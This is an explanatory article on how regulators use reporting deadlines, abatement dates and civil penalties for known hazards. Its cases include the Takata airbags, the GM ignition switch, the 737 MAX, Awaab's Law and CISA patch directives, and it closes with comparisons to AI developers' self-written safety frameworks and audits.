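# Civil penalties and enforceable deadlines for known safety hazards

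## What known hazards, compliance deadlines and civil penalties are

A civil penalty is money that a firm or person owes to the state for breaking a legal duty, and the state can impose it without a criminal conviction. A compliance deadline is the date by which a firm must meet a legal duty. Safety regulators use both to make firms deal with known hazards. A hazard is known once the firm or the regulator has identified it as a source of possible harm. Removing a hazard, or reducing it to a level the law accepts, is legally termed abatement. Regulators of vehicles and consumer products have used civil penalties and compliance deadlines for decades. Legislators have only recently begun to place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Until then, those companies had mostly written their own safety duties.

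### One case from start to finish

For about fifteen years, Takata, a Tokyo-based supplier of car safety equipment, knew that one of its parts could fail and kill, and that the fix was expensive. The part was the airbag inflator, a canister that fills an airbag with gas in a crash. Takata's inflators used ammonium nitrate as a propellant, and some exploded and threw metal fragments into the car. Prosecutors published the company's admissions in January 2017 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*. Takata knew from about 2000 that some inflators did not meet the carmakers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. It sent the carmakers false test reports that omitted ruptures, and its employees, including some key executives, routinely discussed the falsification by email.

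US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about the defect. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), restated this rule in its *Consent Order* with Takata of 3 November 2015. A consent order is a settlement in which a firm accepts binding duties, often with deadlines and agreed penalties for missing them. Takata had filed four defect reports in May 2015, eleven months after NHTSA opened a formal investigation, and it admitted in the order that it had missed the five-day limit.

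The $200 million penalty was then the largest in NHTSA's history, but Takata had to pay only $70 million of it unconditionally, in six instalments running to October 2020. Another $60 million depended on six targets, set between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, for phasing out inflators that lacked a drying agent. Takata would owe $10 million for each target it missed, and NHTSA could still sue to make the company meet that target. The last $70 million would fall due in steps if Takata signed new contracts for ammonium nitrate inflators or if NHTSA found violations that the company had not disclosed.

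*CAS Statement on Takata Consent Decree and Fine* (2015), from the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, criticized this design on the day of the settlement. The group objected that Takata would never have to pay the $130 million in deferred penalties if it merely did what it should have done in 2009 and stopped using ammonium nitrate. That is true, but a deferred penalty has served its purpose if the firm avoids it by doing the required work. The group's objection is stronger if it is about the past, because the settlement guaranteed only $70 million in penalties for years of silence about a lethal defect.

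Collecting even that sum depended on the company staying solvent. By February 2018 Takata's US unit was in bankruptcy, and $40 million of the $70 million was not yet due under the order's timetable. That month the unit agreed to a further $650 million civil penalty in a settlement with 44 state attorneys general. The company did not have the money, and Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the states agreed not to collect the penalty so that more would be left for the victims.

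According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Imposes Largest Civil Penalty in NHTSA’s History on Takata* (2015), NHTSA issued a second order the same day requiring carmakers to have enough replacements on hand for the highest-risk inflators by June 2016 and to provide final repairs for all affected vehicles by the end of 2019. A year after the 2019 deadline, NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reported that carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the roughly 67 million recalled inflators. The comparison is a little unfair to the carmakers, because the recalls covered only about 23 million inflators when NHTSA set the deadline, and repairs also depend on owners bringing their cars in. Still, the vehicle-history company CARFAX counted more than 5 million vehicles on US roads with the defective airbags in *225,000 More Vehicles Receive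 "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags* (2026).

The process has seven steps: knowledge of a hazard, a duty to act, a deadline, a missed deadline, a penalty, payment and changed behaviour. It can break down at any of them. Takata knew of the hazard for years before anyone enforced its duty to act, and the states imposed their penalty but never received payment.

The last link is the hardest to judge. US deaths from Takata inflators rose from 7 at the time of the 2015 orders to at least 28, according to The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*, published in November 2026. The recalls in that article cover a different group of inflators, which contain a drying agent, and the two carmakers acted on early signs of degradation before any had ruptured. Regulators hope for this kind of early action, but the carmakers had also lived through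 the deaths and the largest vehicle recall in US history, so we can't tell from this case how much the penalties on Takata contributed.

### Hazard, risk and what counts as knowing

The UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". It says risk depends on the level of the hazard and how likely it is to cause harm. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of international technical standards, similarly defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

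The hazard in an airbag is a propellant that can break down and explode. The risk differs from car to car because heat and humidity speed the breakdown, so Honda limited its 2026 recall to vehicles from 14 states and territories with hot, humid or changeable climates. The distinction matters in enforcement because a company can concede the hazard but still dispute the risk. Takata did this in the order in which it agreed to pay, stating that it remained confident in the inflators it was making. NHTSA replied in the same order that it did not share this confidence in their long-term performance.

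A hazard can become legally known in three ways, the plainest of which is actual knowledge. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a carmaker must notify the regulator and the owners when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect relates to safety. Under this wording alone, a firm could avoid the duty to notify by never deciding whether a defect relates to safety.

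The law also counts knowledge that a firm should have had. NHTSA interprets the vehicle rules to mean that the five-day deadline starts when the manufacturer knew or should have known of the hazard, and it cites two federal court decisions from the 1980s in cases against General Motors. For consumer products, the penalty statute itself defines "knowingly" to cover what a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have known, including anything that person could have found out by taking due care. This includes the firm's own test results, even if no one read them.

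The difference between the two kinds of knowledge can affect what a firm is willing to sign. The Department of Transportation announced in 2015 that Takata had admitted knowing about a defect and failing to issue a timely recall. In the order itself, Takata made a narrower admission. It conceded that it had not handed over "certain information potentially relevant" to the defects within five days, and said it had not believed at the time that the law required it to. The full account of what the company knew, and when, came only with the criminal case fourteen months later.

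An official finding can establish that a hazard is known without any inquiry into the firm's state of mind. Under US vehicle law, the regulator makes an initial decision that a defect exists, publishes it and sends the manufacturer the supporting information. The manufacturer and any other interested person can then argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. If the regulator's final decision is that a safety defect exists, the regulator must order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge.

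Regulators sometimes identify a hazard when no company is able to carry out the fix. In 2026 NHTSA issued a final decision against a Chinese-made replacement inflator and banned its import and sale, the agency's first such ban in more than two decades. *Air bag inflator kills 11th person* (Rambler Texas Media, 2026) reprinted an agency notice saying that these parts had killed eleven people and had probably entered the country illegally. The ban could not remove inflators already installed in cars, so NHTSA could only urge owners of those cars to have them inspected.

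The Takata order also shifted the burden of continued uncertainty from the public to the manufacturer. Takata had studied the inflator ruptures for at least eight years without finding a definitive root cause, and NHTSA did not want to wait indefinitely for one. It set deadlines of the end of 2018 for inflators without a drying agent and the end of 2019 for those with one. If by then no credible source had found the cause, or Takata had not otherwise shown the inflators to be safe, the agency could order the company to report them as defective.

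### Rules for everyone, orders to one firm

The five-day reporting limit binds every manufacturer, but to penalise a breach, a regulator has to establish when the firm knew, or should have known, about the defect, which can take years of document requests. An order to a single firm avoids most of that dispute. Takata's order set percentage targets for its phase-out, each with a date, and required a senior officer to certify under oath, within fourteen business days of each date, that the company had met them. NHTSA also appointed an independent monitor for five years at Takata's expense. If the monitor reported further violations, Takata would owe deferred penalties.

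An order reaches only the firms it names, though, and regulators usually issue it after harm has occurred. General rules cover more firms and are usually in place before harm occurs. In practice regulators need both. Without the general duty to report, NHTSA would have had much less leverage over Takata when it negotiated the order.

### Civil penalties, criminal penalties and compensation

NHTSA could settle with Takata for $200 million without going to criminal court, under a statute that then allowed civil penalties of up to $7,000 per violation and $35 million for a related series of violations. A criminal penalty requires a conviction, and Takata was convicted of wire fraud for deceiving its customers, not for filing defect reports late. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court sentenced Takata to three years' probation as well as monetary penalties.

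The department described the money as a criminal penalty of $1 billion, but only $25 million of it was a fine. The other $975 million was restitution, compensation that a criminal court orders an offender to pay its victims. Of this, $850 million went into a fund for carmakers' recall and replacement costs, and $125 million went into one for injured people who had not yet settled with the company.

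A large penalty can reduce the money available to compensate victims. Takata's fine could have been as high as $1.5 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried in NPR's *Takata Pleads Guilty In Air Bag Scheme*, but Judge George Caram Steeh thought a fine that large would probably put the company out of business. Steeh called Takata's destruction probably "a fair outcome" but accepted a smaller fine because closing the company would not help victims get paid. The state attorneys general reasoned the same way a year later. When a regulator discovers a serious hazard late, the harm may therefore have already used up the money the firm would have paid as a penalty.

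### Three kinds of deadline

Deadlines for reporting a hazard are short because a report takes little work to write. The difficulty is determining when the reporting period began.

Deadlines for fixing a hazard are longer and more open to negotiation because they depend on parts, factories and engineering. In an ordinary US vehicle recall, the manufacturer names the earliest date on which it can reasonably expect to have the parts and facilities for the repair. The U.S. Code allows the regulator to reject that date. In the 2015 order to the carmakers, NHTSA instead set the schedule itself, using for the first time a power to speed up repairs that Congress created in 2000.

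A third kind of deadline binds the government. On 4 December 2015, a month after the Takata orders, Congress gave the Secretary of Transportation 18 months to issue a rule requiring manufacturers to keep their safety records for at least ten years. Regulators use these records to prove what a firm knew. Congress set no penalty for issuing the rule late, and until the agency issues it, manufacturers have no duty to keep the records for ten years.

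### When the firm writes the duty

AI companies set many of their own safety duties. At least 12 have published or announced safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update to an international review of the evidence. These frameworks are the companies' own policies on how they will test, monitor and control their most capable models, and many of the measures are voluntary. The companies also set out how they will revise the policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR. California and the European Union have begun to add legal requirements, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frameworks that vary widely in how enforceable they are, with no standardised outside audits. A regulator can reject the repair date a carmaker proposes, whereas an AI company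 can write its own duties and later change them.

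## How a hazard becomes known to the regulator

A regulator cannot set a deadline for fixing a hazard it does not know about. Firms usually learn of hazards first because they have the test results, customer complaints and warranty claims. US law requires manufacturers of vehicles and consumer products to report the hazards they find, but in workplaces, inspectors mostly have to find hazards themselves.

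### What starts the clock

The five-day limit for reporting a vehicle defect, which Takata missed, starts when the company decides that the defect is related to safety. It starts earlier if NHTSA can show that the company should have decided sooner.

For consumer products, the reporting deadline depends on when a firm obtains information, not when it makes a decision. According to *How Can My Company Report a Potentially Defective or Hazardous Product?*, guidance from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The duty applies even if the product has not injured anyone. A firm that is unsure may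 investigate first, but CPSC normally allows no more than ten working days. After that, it presumes that the firm has all the information a reasonable and diligent investigation would have produced. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the first information a firm receives about a potential hazard may be enough to start the 24-hour period.

Two other rules reduce the drawbacks of reporting for firms. A firm can deny in its report that the product is defective. The commission generally can't publish the report unless it has filed a complaint, settled with the firm, issued a public health or safety finding, or obtained the firm's consent. Confidentiality presumably makes firms more willing to report, but consumers may keep using the product while the report is confidential.

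Employers must report a death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 8 hours, and a hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye within 24. To find hazards before they cause such harm, OSHA depends largely on inspections and worker complaints. An inspector who finds a hazard can issue a citation, a written notice of a violation. If no OSHA standard covers the hazard, the inspector can cite the employer under the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Congress meant the clause as a catchall because OSHA could not write a standard for every kind of job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*.

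OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the agency's instructions to its inspectors, lists four things that OSHA must prove under the clause:

- the employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard that its own employees faced;
- the hazard was recognised;
- it was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
- a feasible and useful way to correct it existed.

OSHA can generally cite an employer only if employees were exposed to the hazard within the six months before the citation. If the employer concealed the hazard, the six months run instead from when OSHA learned of it or should have learned of it.

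A hazard counts as recognised if the employer knew about it, if the employer's industry knew about it, or if any reasonable person would have seen it. OSHA reserves the last test for flagrant cases, such as dumping bricks without warning down an open chute into an alley where people were working. Knowledge in some other industry is generally not enough. OSHA can lose on this point even after an accident. An accident at Penrod Drilling led to an investigation and a citation, but a judge threw it out because the government had not proved that the hazard was recognised. A majority of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) adopted the judge's decision over a dissent.

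### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) missed its five-day deadline by about twenty months. The hazard was an ignition switch that turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move it out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine and could keep the front airbags from inflating in a crash.

Most of this account comes from *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, in which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes the 2015 criminal settlement. GM engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch did not meet the company's own specification, and the engineer in charge approved it anyway. In 2004 and 2005, customers, journalists and GM's own employees reported sudden stalls. Engineers decided that the switch was not a safety concern and left it unchanged, citing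 cost among other factors. They also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. GM sent dealers a note with tips for drivers, and in June 2005 it assured the public that the switch was not a safety problem.

For eleven years GM's engineers, safety investigators and lawyers treated the switch as a "customer satisfaction" problem because they wrongly believed that people could still steer a stalled car, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). This label mattered a great deal because the rule's time limit starts when the company decides that a defect concerns safety.

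In 2007 and again in 2010, NHTSA reviewed data on airbags that had failed to inflate in the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the affected models. Each time it concluded that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014), which pointed out that GM had not told the agency about the defect. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* found that NHTSA's defects office had identified the airbag failures as a potential safety issue and decided not to investigate. As early as 2007, the agency had information indicating that the switch had contributed to fatal accidents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*. GM's failure to report the defect explains part of the delay, but NHTSA might have acted sooner if it had better analyzed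 the information it already had.

By spring 2012, GM staff investigating the airbag failures had traced them to the switch in at least some Cobalts and knew of several deaths. Some supervisors and company lawyers knew too. Instead of starting a recall, staff kept the inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process, while they worked out how to present the problem. For about another year, dealers sold used cars with the switch, and GM certified that the cars' ignition systems met all safety standards. GM first reported the defect on 7 February 2014, for 619,122 vehicles. Two further reports brought the total to 2,190,934 by the end of March.

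In a consent order that May, GM admitted that it had missed the five-day limit and agreed to pay the statutory maximum of $35 million. The law counted each vehicle as a separate violation, so the penalty could have reached about $15.3 billion without the cap. The $35 million came to about $16 a car. GM also owed NHTSA $7,000 a day for answering the agency's questions late. The Department of Transportation used the announcement to ask Congress to raise the cap to $300 million.

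GM settled the criminal case in September 2015. Prosecutors charged the company with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud, but agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM paid $900 million, accepted an independent monitor and met the agreement's other terms. They had charged no employees by the time of the settlement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *GM to pay $900M over switch charges* (2015). Reuters put GM's total costs from the switch at more than $2 billion, so the civil penalty for late reporting was less than 2% of the total.

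GM had linked 13 deaths to the ignition switch when it announced the recall. The compensation fund it later set up accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and paid out $594.5 million (Los Angeles Times, *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million*, 2015). CNNMoney (2015) reported that in 74% of the accepted deaths the people in the car were partly responsible, for example because the driver was drunk or speeding or someone wore no seat belt. Even so, the known death toll rose more than ninefold after the fund invited claims and offered to pay them.

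### Why a firm may prefer not to know

A regulator cannot learn of a hazard from a firm's records if the firm neither tested for it nor wrote down its concerns. CNNMoney (2014) reported that a 2008 GM training presentation told some staff to avoid certain words in their documents, including "Hindenburg" and "Kevorkianesque" but also "safety" and "defect". Staff were to write that a part "does not perform to design". GM said the banned words were vague, and an engineer does learn more from a note that the wipers ran for a few seconds and then stopped than from a word like "Kevorkianesque". But the presentation also urged staff to consider how outsiders would interpret their documents, and "safety" and "defect" are the terms that determine when a firm must report. David Friedman, then NHTSA's acting head, said the guidance discouraged open discussion of potential problems. GM replied that it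 encouraged employees to be factual and now had a programme that recognised those who raised safety issues.

Some GM employees told Anton Valukas, the outside lawyer who investigated the affair for the company, that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes Valukas calling this belief an "urban myth". If he is right, fear of lawsuits was enough to stop employees from taking notes, without an order. Insurance Journal reported from Valukas's findings that GM's lawyers had failed to heed warnings that the company could owe punitive damages.

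Staff have good reason to fear a paper trail. OSHA tells its inspectors to look for company memos, safety rules and near misses as evidence that an employer recognised a hazard. A past fix can also count against an employer that let it lapse. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, points out that internal safety reports and risk analyses are also admissible in product liability law as proof of what a company knew. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, argues that firms therefore suppress the findings of their investigations instead of circulating them to prevent the next incident. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

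The incentive to stay ignorant is probably strongest for new hazards. An employer gains little by not knowing about a danger that its whole industry recognizes, because the regulator can use the industry's knowledge to support a citation. But if only one firm has run the tests that would reveal a danger, its own records may be the only proof that anyone knew. An AI developer testing an unreleased model is often in that position.

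### Making ignorance expensive

The main legal remedy for firms that avoid looking for hazards is the "should have known" standard, which CPSC applies through its ten-day presumption. OSHA can use an employer's failure to inspect its workplace regularly as evidence that it could have known of a hazard. In product liability cases, courts have treated sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, according to *Operational Agency*. These rules remove much of the benefit of not looking, but only if someone can say what a reasonable test would have been. That was easy for the ignition switch, because GM had a torque specification and the prototype failed it. It would be harder for regulators to do for a new kind of AI system with few agreed tests.

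The second reply is to penalize late reporting. NHTSA obtained $124.5 million from carmakers that reported late in the five years to May 2014, including $35 million from GM. But a company that has already missed the deadline brings the penalty on itself by reporting. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the timing of GM's first report 19 days after receiving it. So many cars were involved that GM's penalty was bound to reach the cap. Waiting another year to report would therefore not have increased the penalty, although it would have made the criminal case worse.

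NHTSA's order with GM also addressed the weakness of a deadline that starts only when the manufacturer decides there is a defect. For a year, GM had to send the agency a monthly list of every safety issue its own investigators were considering, whether or not they had reached a conclusion. It also had to stop postponing recall decisions just because it had not yet found the precise cause or a remedy.

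Regulators can also reduce penalties for firms that report their own violations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual terms of such a safe harbour. A firm that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases. US vehicle law has a narrower version, under which a person who corrects a misleading or missing report within about 30 days can escape criminal penalties, but only if they did not know at the time that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). GM acted far too late to qualify. Prosecutors did give it credit for its swift internal investigation, for volunteering privileged documents and for compensating victims, but GM did all of this after the recall, and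 credit for such late cooperation gives a firm little reason to report sooner.

One objection to disclosure discounts is that they reward trivial confessions. A firm can admit to late paperwork, collect the discount and a reputation for candour, and keep quiet about a defect that could cost it billions. Judging by GM's figures, this is a serious problem. If NHTSA had offered to waive the whole $35 million penalty in return for an early report, the waiver would have been worth very little compared with the cost of the recall and lawsuits that the report would also have set off. A discount is a strong incentive only where the regulator's penalty is a large part of what the firm stands to lose.

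CPSC's experience is relevant, though it concerns a duty to report and not a penalty discount. The commission advises firms to report when in doubt, and many of the reports it receives need no corrective action because its staff find no substantial hazard. Sorting through them is worthwhile if they include the serious cases. But NHTSA missed the ignition switch defect when it already had relevant information in its files, so a large volume of minor reports can also do harm. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor measure of whether a discount works. A better test would be to compare what firms disclose with what inspectors find at similar firms.

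Whistleblower protection helps when notes are missing, because employees can report what they remember. Makers and sellers of consumer products cannot legally fire or punish a worker for reporting a violation to the employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. GM's consent order required it to enforce its own policy against retaliation. Most of GM's duties under the order ended after three years, but this one continued, along with the training on honest documentation and the ban on postponing recall decisions. Legal protection doesn't remove the fear of retaliation, however. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys at Boeing, which certified most of the 737 MAX on the US aviation regulator's behalf. In those surveys, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

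### Protection for those who audit AI developers

California and the EU have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents, but a hazard that has not yet caused an incident may be known only to the company. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine the most advanced developers' systems and practices, with access to non-public information. The company's board would receive the full audit report, including recommendations for fixing any problems. The board could then hardly claim that it didn't know about those problems. This is a good reason to have audits, but it could also lead a nervous developer to prefer a shallow one.

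The proposed safe harbour would protect auditors and independent researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test in good faith, disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Auditors may turn down the riskiest systems for fear that a developer will sue over an unwelcome result, and independent researchers fear losing their accounts for breaking a company's terms of service. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a law. These protections would not reduce the penalty for a developer that finds a hazard in its own model and reports it.

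Others have proposed shielding the developers themselves from liability if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues do not endorse this, and say that any such shield would need a very narrow scope. They find the case for one strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that best practice could not plausibly have prevented. They think a broad shield in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns against blanket immunity for developers that obtain a certificate, and suggests that governments make it easier to file voluntary, anonymised reports to an incident database. Such reports would help other developers learn about a hazard, but the regulator could not impose a deadline unless it could trace a report to a firm.

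## How the time allowed for a fix is set

Once a regulator has identified a hazard and who is responsible for it, the regulator has to decide how long the fix may take. People stay exposed until the hazard is fixed, but a firm with too little time may miss the deadline or do the repair badly. Some regulators base the deadline on what the particular firm can manage. Others calculate it from the risk, or apply one limit to every hazard of the same class. Lawmakers have occasionally set a deadline before anyone knew how to fix the hazard.

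### What the employer can manage

An OSHA citation includes an abatement date, by which the employer must correct the violation. According to an OSHA manual quoted in SafetyNow's *How to get an extension to correct a violation*, the date should allow time "within which the employer can reasonably be expected to correct the violation". Replacing a missing machine guard might take a day, while installing a ventilation system might take months.

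An employer can contest the correction date even if it accepts the citation and the penalty. It must do so in writing within 15 working days, and OSHA cannot extend that period. An employer that contests a citation in good faith generally does not have to correct the hazard until the review commission rules, so a dispute about the date can prolong workers' exposure.

An employer that accepted the date but later finds it can't meet it can petition for more time. The rule, quoted in vLex's *Section 76 Petition for Modification of Abatement* (2008), requires that the employer has tried in good faith to comply and that factors beyond its reasonable control caused the delay. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the petition has to list the steps taken, how much more time is needed and why, and how the employer is protecting workers in the meantime. A shortage of equipment or specialist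 staff can count as a reason. The employer must also post the petition where workers will see it. According to FindLaw's *Petitions for modification of abatement date*, OSHA must then wait 15 working days before approving it, and if OSHA or the workers object, the review commission decides.

This approach suits workplaces, where the same hazard can be easy to remove in one building and very hard in another. But the date depends on how difficult the repair is, not how dangerous the hazard is. Two workers can face the same danger for very different lengths of time because one employer's supplier is out of stock. The employer also knows more than the inspector about its suppliers and budget, so it can ask for more time than it needs. Letting workers object helps, since they can often see whether any work is going on. The requirement to protect workers in the meantime matters even more, because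 a long wait does less harm if a temporary measure has already removed most of the danger.

### Dates calculated from risk

Aviation regulators first decide how much extra risk they will accept while aircraft fly with an unrepaired defect. The time allowed for the repair is roughly that risk divided by the estimated rate of accidents the defect will cause, so a defect twice as likely to cause an accident must be fixed in half the time.

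The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes guidance on these "reaction times". The slides *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* describe its purpose as limiting the added risk after someone finds a defect and confining it to a small fraction of the aircraft's life. EASA lists accident rates and the flying time it suggests for each. Each rate multiplied by its time gives 0.00015, so the guidance allows each aircraft about a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe before its repair.

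Suppose that engineers expect a defect to cause one catastrophe in every 10 million flying hours. The calculation is then

0.00015 ÷ 0.0000001 per hour = 1,500 hours,

which EASA treats as about six months of airline service. For an airliner that flies 60,000 hours in its life, this is 2.5% of the total. At one catastrophe per million hours the time drops to 150 hours, or three weeks. At one per 100,000 hours it is 15 hours, enough for little more than flying the aircraft back to base.

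The method lets a regulator explain why one defect gets six months and another gets three weeks, and it treats manufacturers alike. But it depends entirely on the accident rate, which engineers may have to estimate from one or two events. If the true rate is ten times their estimate, the deadline is ten times too long. The European guidance models failures as equally likely in every hour of flight, which is wrong for parts that wear out, because a cracking part, for example, becomes more dangerous as the deadline approaches.

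The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more detailed method. It published a revised draft of its handbook for comment in March 2025, as MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) reported, to replace a version from 2011. In the draft, FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, engineers calculate the risk to a whole fleet by multiplying

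- the number of times they expect the fault to occur, which for a fault with a constant rate is its frequency times the fleet's flying time;
- the probability that the fault, once it occurs, leads to an accident;
- the severity of that accident, which is the number of people aboard times the share of them likely to die.

For parts that wear out, engineers use a separate calculation in which the chance of failure changes with age. For aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, they use the share of occupants killed instead of the number of deaths, so a crash does not count as minor just because the aircraft was small.

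Engineers also calculate the risk to one person per hour of flight. Both figures are necessary because a rare type of aircraft could be very dangerous to fly in and still add few deaths to the fleet total. The FAA then calculates how many days will pass before the fleet's accumulated risk reaches a guideline level. Managers use this number to plan the repair programme, and a 90-day forecast of the risk to decide which problems need staff first.

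The handbook is not legally binding, and a draft FAA policy statement describes the risk calculation as one of several factors in a decision, so neither sets a deadline automatically. Managers can therefore overrule a risk estimate they have reason to distrust, but they can also let an aircraft keep flying when the estimated risk is high.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should recognise the problem and cut power to the motor moving the tail. Boeing began to rewrite the software, and the FAA let airlines keep flying the aircraft during the months it expected the rewrite to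 take.

In early December FAA engineers used the fleet-risk method to estimate that, if Boeing never changed the software, there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years on average. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later. The FAA considered this risk unacceptable and had already decided that Boeing must replace the software. But the estimate covered a future fleet of several thousand aircraft, and fewer than 400 were in service. It implied only a small chance of another crash during the few months that the fix should have taken, probably a few percent at most.

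The second crash, on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people aboard an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX that still had the old software. Regulators around the world then grounded the model. The FAA did not clear the new software until November 2020, two years after the first crash.

An unlikely event does not prove that an estimate was wrong, but one of the inputs to this estimate was very weak. The engineers assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly to the fault within seconds. At the time, MCAS was known to have malfunctioned in this way on two flights, both on the same aircraft. On one, the crew recovered with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and on the other, everyone died. The FAA could reasonably expect crews to do better once they knew about the problem, but it had little evidence that they would do that much better. US accident investigators later found that Boeing's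 assumptions about pilots had not allowed for the many alarms that the fault sets off at once. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor, as the directive instructed, but still could not regain control.

Because the method multiplies its inputs, an error in one of them changes the deadline by the same factor. If one crew in four would have failed instead of one in a hundred, the risk was 25 times the estimate, and the eight-month deadline should have been about ten days. Boeing could not have rewritten the software in ten days, so the FAA would have had to ground the fleet.

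Congress asked the National Academies to review the method, and the resulting *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the handbook nor the order behind it gave explicit guidance on how uncertainty in the results should affect decisions. This gap could have mattered a lot for the 737 MAX, because an engineer who had to give a range for the pilots' failure rate could hardly have justified an upper limit of 1%. The National Academies also learned that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method, and recommended that the agency designate several within six months.

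### Fixed limits for damp and mould

Most regulators could not do such a calculation for each hazard. A landlord with thousands of homes receives reports of mould every week, and nobody knows the probability that a given patch will make a child ill. England instead sets fixed time limits for landlords under Awaab's Law, named after Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died in 2020 after long exposure to mould in his family's flat in Rochdale. The law has applied since 27 October 2025 to social housing (homes rented out by local councils and housing associations), but not to private tenancies.

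A landlord must investigate an emergency hazard and make it safe within 24 hours. For damp and mould that pose a significant but less urgent risk, it has ten working days to investigate after becoming aware of a potential hazard, according to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau's account of the draft guidance. It then has five working days to make the home safe. If it can't do so in time, it must offer the tenants somewhere else to live at its own expense. Longer works to stop the problem coming back can start later, but within twelve weeks. A short limit is more realistic when it covers only making the home safe, and not longer works such as rebuilding a wall.

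Campaigners had asked for 14 calendar days to investigate and 7 to begin repairs, and the *Awaab's Law Consultation Stage Impact Assessment* reported broad agreement among landlords and residents that this was practicable. The final limits of ten and five working days are about the same length. The government did not derive them from medical evidence, and officials said that different timescales would not change the assessment's overall conclusions, so the exact limits are partly a matter of convention. They are still useful because a tenant can tell that the landlord is late by counting working days on a calendar, without understanding a risk model.

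When the law sets fixed time limits, disputes are about how a hazard is classified rather than when it should be fixed. According to Shelter's *How Awaab's law changes the rules on hazards in social housing*, a hazard is significant if a reasonable landlord would make it safe urgently, but not within 24 hours. Mould that is a significant hazard in one home might be an emergency in another where a young child or someone pregnant lives. A landlord therefore has to know something about its tenants to classify a hazard correctly. If it treats an emergency as a significant hazard, it may allow itself three weeks when the law allows one day.

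The start date of a time limit can also cause problems. Shelter's *Hazards in social housing* explains that if a tenant reported a problem before the law took effect, the landlord's new duties begin only when someone raises a concern about it again or the hazard materially changes. Unless the hazard changed, the tenants who had been waiting longest had to complain again to benefit from the limits.

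The government has extended Awaab's Law in stages. The housing ministry's *Safer social homes with stronger Awaab's Law protections* (MHCLG, 2026) set 30 November 2026 as the date for adding hazards such as broken heating and drainage problems, and a further extension is due in 2027. Starting with damp and mould gave landlords time to hire staff, but tenants with other equally serious hazards had to wait a year or more for the same protection, unless the hazard was an emergency.

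### Three days for the worst software flaws

In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing a list of software flaws that attackers were already using, and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a due date. The deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), and some were much shorter. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

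CISA replaced this system on 10 June 2026. Attackers can study a software update to work out which flaw it repairs, and then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the new directive, the agency warned that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between an update's release and the first attacks. Agencies now have to ask four questions about each flaw:

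- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
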